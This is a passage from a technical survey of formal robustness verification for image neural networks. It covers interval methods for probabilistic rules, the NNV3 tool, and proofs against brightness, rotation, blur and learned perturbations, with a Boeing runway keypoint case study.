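p = 1 − r(1 − b) = (1 − r) + rb.

Suppose that small changes to the image can move r anywhere between 0.6 and 0.8, and b between 0.7 and 0.9. With b fixed, p changes in a straight line as r changes, and the same is true with the roles reversed. The extremes of p must therefore lie at the ends of the ranges:

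| | b = 0.7 | b = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

So p always lies between 0.76 and 0.94. The system counts as robust if p stays above 0.5, and here it does.

With n symbols there may be 2ⁿ corners to check, and calculating the probability at even one corner can be hard when the rules are complicated. Manginas and colleagues prove that a decision version of this problem is NP^PP-complete, which roughly means that it combines a search through many candidates with a hard probability calculation for each. A program can do much of the probability calculation in advance by compiling the rules into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications, but it must still search the corners.

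Their method avoids the search by passing intervals through the circuit. In the example, 1 − r lies between 0.2 and 0.4, and rb between 0.42 and 0.72, so the sum lies between 0.62 and 1.12. This over-approximation includes impossible probabilities above 1 because it allows r to be high in one term and low in the other. Its lower limit is still above 0.5, so the proof succeeds. With wider ranges, such as 0.5 to 0.9 for r and 0.6 to 0.8 for b, the true minimum is 0.64 but the interval method gives 0.4, which leaves the query undecided.

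Because the circuit uses only simple arithmetic, it can be attached to the end of the network, and an existing network verifier can process both as one large network. Manginas and colleagues tested this interval method on a standard benchmark in which a network reads several handwritten digits and the rules calculate the probability of each possible sum. They compared it with a hybrid method that uses intervals for the network and an exact solver for the rules. With pixel changes of up to 0.001, both methods proved 90.60% of the two-digit sums robust. For five digits, the hybrid proved slightly more sums robust, 78.31% against 76.67%. With changes of up to 0.01, the interval method completed every five-digit case, while the hybrid could not finish any in 72 hours.

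The driving experiment was less successful. It used 3,143 frames from ROAD-R, a collection of 22 annotated dashcam videos. One network detected red lights and cars in front, and another chose between braking and accelerating. The rules were that the car must brake for a red light or a car in front, and must do exactly one of braking and accelerating. Each check took about 0.09 seconds, but the share of test frames proved robust fell quickly as the permitted change per pixel grew:

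| Largest change per pixel | Frames proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image are about 0.004 apart. Even the largest change in the table is a quarter of that, so none of these proofs covers any image the camera could record other than the original. The intervals may be too loose, so the zero does not mean that the networks failed. The experiment shows that the method is fast enough for images of 240 by 320 pixels, but it does not yet show that the method gives useful guarantees for them.

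Unlike an agent that acts over time, this system examines one frame and calculates one probability, and its decision to brake has no effect on the next frame. The probability reflects the network's confidence, not how often cars obey the rule on real roads. The rule can also hold when the network misreads the scene. If the network misses a red light and accelerates, with r and b both at 0.05, the simple rule above still holds with probability 0.95. A closed-loop check could show what happens next only if its model included the real traffic light as well as the network's prediction about it.

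### What another group's tool covers

Other groups have extended verification in different directions. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of an open-source tool developed mainly at Vanderbilt University. Earlier versions handled recurrent networks and control systems that contain networks. The new version can also verify video classifiers and networks that process graphs such as power grids, check fairness properties, and account for small changes to a network's weights, which can occur when engineers compress it.

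In a test on four-frame videos of handwritten digits, NNV3 proved 7 of 10 cases robust at each of three perturbation sizes, the largest being 3/255 per pixel. In a test with changed network weights, it proved that 69 of 100 images kept a safe classification, while an earlier method proved this for 13.

For networks too large for a full proof, NNV3 offers a statistical guarantee based on samples. Tumlin and colleagues used it to check three properties of an object detector, in about two minutes each. With at least 99.9% confidence, the calculated set contains the network's output for at least 99.9% of inputs drawn from the sampling distribution. The guarantee allows rare exceptions, which a sound proof would rule out. NNV3 does not yet support networks that use attention, which transformers rely on, and its listed features do not include strategic properties or groups of unlimited size.

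## How can image networks be verified against blur, rotation and changing light?

To check a network against a semantic perturbation, a verifier needs an exact description of the images to cover. This description has two parts. A function T takes the original image x and a parameter κ, such as an angle, and returns the changed image. A range B lists the parameter values allowed. The set of images is then

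S = { T(x, κ) : κ in B }

and the network is robust at x if it gives every image in S the same label as x.

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. If only one parameter varies, such as the angle of rotation, the images in S form a curve through the 784-dimensional space of possible images. The shape of this curve largely determines how hard the verification is. Changing the brightness moves the image along a straight line, which linear constraints describe exactly. Rotating the image moves it along a bent curve, which a verifier that relies on linear constraints has to enclose in a larger set.

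### Early work on shifts and brightness

*Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) defined robustness to such changes and gave one of the first methods for proving it. The paper illustrated the weakness of norm bounds with two altered copies of an MNIST digit. The largest change to any pixel was 17.16 in the brightened copy and 16.02 in the noisy copy, even though the noisy copy was harder to recognise.

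Their method adds the perturbation as extra layers at the front of the network. For brightness and contrast, each pixel p becomes μp + ν, with the same μ and ν across the whole image. The original image is fixed, so the new pixel values are linear in μ and ν. For shifts, the MILP has one binary variable per possible shift and requires exactly one to equal 1. Shifts of up to one pixel in each direction need nine variables.

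This covers only whole-pixel shifts. To allow for fractional shifts, Kouvaros and Lomuscio also let each pixel vary by a small amount. That step brings back a norm-bounded set, so a counterexample may be an image that no shift produces.

Lomuscio and his colleagues took a small network with 93% accuracy and tested it on 100 digits that it had classified correctly. Their tool, Venus, proved none of the digits robust to shifts, and at most two robust to changes in brightness and contrast. The method was useful mainly for finding faults. When they added more than 10,000 transformed images from Venus to a network's training set, its accuracy on transformed digits rose from 19% to 26%.

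### Light that varies across the image

Outdoor light rarely changes evenly. A low sun may brighten one side of a picture and leave the other dark. A bias field models this by multiplying each pixel by a factor that varies smoothly across the image. In a row of three pixels, for example, the factors might be 1 − s, 1 and 1 + s, where s controls how steeply the brightness changes. The new pixel values are linear in s, so this perturbation can also be encoded as an extra layer.

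Henriksen, Hammernik, Rueckert and Lomuscio developed the idea in *Bias Field Robustness Verification of Large Neural Image Classifiers* (2021). Their tool could analyse networks with up to 6.5 million ReLU units, while the network in the 2018 study had 1,481 nodes. The annual competition for verification tools then included a bias-field benchmark, as Müller, Brix and colleagues report in *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022). Its 16 inputs described the light and replaced the 3,072 colour values of an image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

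Having fewer inputs makes input splitting practical. If a query is too hard, the verifier cuts the range of one input in half and checks each half separately, where its bounds are tighter. Cutting each of 16 inputs once gives 65,536 pieces, which is manageable, but doing the same with 3,072 inputs gives far too many to check.

Verification can only prove a network robust if it already is, so the group also worked on training. In *Robust Training of Neural Networks against Bias Field Perturbations*, Henriksen and Lomuscio (2023) trained networks using bounds that track how quantities depend on one another. These networks had up to 31% higher certified robustness than networks trained with plain intervals, and were also more accurate.

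### Why rotation is harder

To rotate an image, software takes each pixel of the new image, finds the point in the original that lands there, and blends the four pixels around that point. Both steps are nonlinear, because the point moves along an arc as the angle grows and the blending weights multiply its horizontal and vertical distances from those four pixels. When the point crosses into a new square of the grid, the software blends a different set of four pixels, which can abruptly change how fast the new pixel's brightness varies with the angle. A pixel beside a thin pen stroke may go from black to white and back within a few degrees.

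The simplest way to enclose such a curve is to give each pixel a lowest and a highest value, but this discards how the pixel's value depends on the angle. An earlier tool, DeepG, keeps each pixel's value between two straight lines, both functions of the angle. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), Batten, Zheng, Lomuscio and colleagues use several lines on each side, and the value must lie above all the lower lines and below all the upper ones.

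They fit the lower lines in three steps:

1. They sample angles at random and calculate the pixel's exact value at each.
2. They divide the range of angles into parts. For each part, a linear program finds the line that fits the samples there most closely while staying at or below every sample in the whole range.
3. They lower the lines far enough to be valid between the samples as well.

The third step needs a Lipschitz bound, which is a limit on how fast a quantity can change. Suppose the samples are one degree apart and the difference between line and curve changes by at most 0.04 per degree. No angle is more than half a degree from a sample, so the curve can dip below the line by at most 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.02 puts it at or below the curve at every angle. If the required shift is too large, the algorithm divides the range further and samples again. Upper lines are handled the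 same way, except that the algorithm raises them.

Batten and colleagues tested the method on a convolutional network and 50 MNIST images, using two lines on each side and a limit of 30 minutes per query. The table gives the share of images that Venus proved robust.

| Change | One line per side | Two lines per side |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation (up to 10 degrees) | 20% | 48% |
| Shearing | 18% | 50% |
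| Scaling | 0% | 10% |
| Translation | 0% | 32% |

Most of the other images are undecided. With two lines per side, Venus found no counterexamples for rotation, shearing or translation, so the queries it did not verify ended without an answer.

The counterexamples Venus reports can be false. On a smaller network with two layers, Venus settled every shearing query with both kinds of bounds. With one line per side, it proved 20% of the 50 images robust and reported counterexamples for 80%. With two lines per side, it proved 26% robust and reported counterexamples for 74%. The tighter bounds therefore proved at least three images robust for which Venus had reported counterexamples under the looser bounds, so no shear can produce those counterexamples. An engineer can catch such cases by applying the reported shear to the original image and running the network on the result.

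On CIFAR-10, adding a second line per side made little difference. DeepG had certified 54.2% of images against a combined rotation and shear. Batten and colleagues certified 65.0% with one line per side and 66.0% with two. Most of the gain over DeepG came from a more precise verifier, as they acknowledge, and from added limits on the pixel values. The second line had little to improve because they had split the query into four small ranges, and the curve is nearly straight over a small range.

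### Blur with a single parameter

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of itself and its neighbours, using a grid of weights called a kernel. A box blur gives every pixel in a square the same weight, while the kernel for camera shake has its weights along a line in the direction of movement. A sharpening kernel gives the central pixel a weight of 2 and subtracts a quarter of each of its four nearest neighbours.

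Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, control the strength of such a change with one number, z. At z = 0 the image stays as it was, and at z = 1 the kernel has its full effect. Take a row of three pixels, (0, 0.9, 0), with black beyond both ends. A three-pixel average turns it into (0.3, 0.3, 0.3). Blending the two gives

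(0.3z, 0.9 − 0.6z, 0.3z).

All three pixel values depend on z. When the middle one falls to 0.6, z must be 0.5, so the outer two must both be 0.15. Because every value is linear in z, a single extra layer with z as its only input represents the whole set exactly, and any counterexample is a real member of the set.

An earlier method, by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed, lets each pixel take any value between the darkest and the brightest in its neighbourhood. In the example, all three pixels could then vary independently between 0 and 0.9, so the set would include an all-black row. When Brückner and Lomuscio ran this method on four benchmarks, it never proved robustness, even with the smallest kernel.

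Their method settled every query on ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 11.7 million parameters. For every kernel, it proved between 44 and 47 of 50 images robust at strengths up to 0.2. The table gives the number proved robust when z could go up to 1. Venus found a counterexample for every image that was not proved robust.

| Kernel size | Box blur | Sharpening | Camera shake at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
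| 3 × 3 | 32 | 46 | 40 |
| 5 × 5 | 22 | 43 | 26 |
| 7 × 7 | 14 | 40 | 21 |
| 9 × 9 | 10 | 40 | 17 |

A CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide, so a 9 × 9 blur removes a lot of detail, and some of these failures may be unavoidable. Robustness also depended on the direction of the shake. On the MNIST networks, 36 of 45 cases were robust to the full 9 × 9 shake at 90 degrees but only 13 at 135 degrees, a weakness that an average over all directions would hide.

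The parameter z controls the mix of the sharp image and the fully blurred one, which does not quite correspond to how far a camera moves. At z = 0.5, the picture is an even mixture of the two, while a camera that shakes half as far produces a shorter smear. To cover shorter smears, an engineer has to run further queries with smaller kernels.

### Distortions that a fixed kernel misses

In the 2026 conference paper *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations*, Duong, Nguyen and colleagues object that verification with fixed kernels misses some blurs. Proofs for shake at 0 and 45 degrees do not cover shake at 30 degrees. The kernel weights can also change only in fixed proportions, so the proofs do not cover a slightly lopsided blur.

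Their tool, VeriDou, gives each weight its own variable. To cover every direction from 0 to 45 degrees with a 5 × 5 kernel, it lets 11 of the 25 weights vary between 0 and 1/5. It can also add independent noise to each pixel, because a vibrating camera may produce both blur and sensor noise. The table gives results for 300 queries about horizontal shake, all with the same underlying verifier and a 30-second limit.

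| Set of images | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | 169 | 73 | 58 |
| Free weights | 135 | 120 | 45 |
| Free weights and noise on every pixel | 50 | 206 | 44 |

A proof for a fixed kernel remains valid for the images it covers, but these results show that it implies little about nearby distortions. However, the wider set also contains images that no shaking camera would take. A blur kernel's weights normally add up to 1, which preserves the overall brightness, but VeriDou does not require this. If all 11 weights equal 1/5, the image becomes more than twice as bright. Duong and colleagues address realism by measuring how similar the counterexamples are to the original images, and they report high similarity. That supports treating many of the counterexamples as genuine faults, though not necessarily as faults caused by blur.

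Verification also takes longer when the kernels have more freedom. In one test with more general kernels, timeouts rose from 75 to 165 out of 300 as the share of free weights increased from 20% to 100%. VeriDou's wider set of kernels suits a search for unknown weaknesses. If engineers have measured a camera's vibrations, the narrower kernels give results that are easier to obtain and interpret.

### Changes that no formula describes

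Nobody can write down how each pixel changes when a car turns to show its other side, or when a person puts on glasses. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, learn such changes from data using a generative model. Its encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, the latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. Similar images should have nearby codes, so a set of codes can serve as a specification. Hanspal and Lomuscio propose three types:

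- a segment between the codes of two images, such as one object in two poses
- an axis, along which only the numbers trained to represent one attribute vary, such as hair colour or distance from the camera
- a region around the code of one image, which should contain its common variations

Earlier work placed the decoder in front of the network and verified the two together. This takes a lot of computation, and it checks the network on the decoder's images, which may be less sharp or varied than real ones. If the decoder cannot generate glasses, the verifier may report that the network tolerates glasses even though none of the images contained any.

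Hanspal and Lomuscio instead split the network into early layers, which extract features from the image, and later layers, which choose the label. They attach an invertible encoder to the features, so that each code corresponds to exactly one set of features. The verifier converts the set of codes back into features and checks only the later layers. The calculation also excludes the decoder, which after training only displays counterexamples as pictures.

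A proof then guarantees the same label for every code in the set, but a real photograph of the turned car may have a code outside it. Hanspal and Lomuscio acknowledge this and measure how well their sets capture the intended changes, though these measurements are tests rather than proofs. The method is also somewhat circular, because the network's own early layers help to define the specification. If those layers encode one view of the car badly, its code may fall outside the set and go unchecked. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that the early layers and the added encoder together act as an ordinary encoder, so the earlier approach has the same weakness. This is a fair defence of their method against the earlier one, but it does not remove the weakness.

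### Finding a runway

The group's most industrial application is a Boeing prototype that uses a camera to estimate an aircraft's pose, meaning its position and orientation, during landing. Kouvaros, Leofante and colleagues, including Lomuscio and Boeing researchers, verified the prototype's central network in *Verification of Semantic Key Point Detection for Aircraft Pose Estimation* (2023).

The system shrinks the camera image to 112 × 112 grey pixels. A network with 75 layers then locates 16 key points on the runway: its four corners, four points on the threshold marking and eight on the touchdown markings. For each key point, the network scores every pixel, and the pixel with the highest score becomes the point's location. A standard geometric algorithm, Perspective-n-Point, calculates the aircraft's pose from these locations and the points' known positions on the ground.

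The team checked whether all 16 points stay on exactly the same pixels when the image changes. They used 20 images and limited each query to three hours.

| Change | Largest amount | Proved robust | Counterexample | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.00005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.0005 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.05 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.005 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.05 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
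| Independent noise | 0.00000001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent noise | 0.001 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a brightness change of 0.05 is about 13 grey levels in an 8-bit image, so the proofs for 16 images cover a visible change. The noise proofs only cover changes up to a limit about 400,000 times smaller than one grey level. The network did better when noise affected only small patches around the key points. It was robust to noise of 0.01 on all the images with patches of size 2, but on none with patches of size 64.

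None of these proofs limits the position error in metres, because the pose calculation is outside the verified model. If all 16 points stay in place, the calculation returns the same pose, so the change in light adds no error, but any error in the original pose remains. The check fails if even one point moves by a single pixel, whether that shifts the estimated position by centimetres or by many metres. The team did not calculate the size of that shift.

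In *Paper on verification of key point detection accepted at KR2023* (2023), a news item from Imperial's SAIL group, Kouvaros lists verifying properties of the whole system as future work. Other researchers have since taken two approaches to this problem. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) aims to certify that the final pose estimate, and not just the key points, stays stable under semantic perturbations.

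*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a method that checks during flight whether the key points the network detects are consistent with one another, rather than verifying the network itself. The method then bounds the largest pose error that this check could miss. At one kilometre from the runway, the bound on the error along the aircraft's track falls from over 400 metres with four key points to about 32 metres with 20. The reported bounds are for one or two faulty key points at a time, so they would not cover a shadow that displaced five together.
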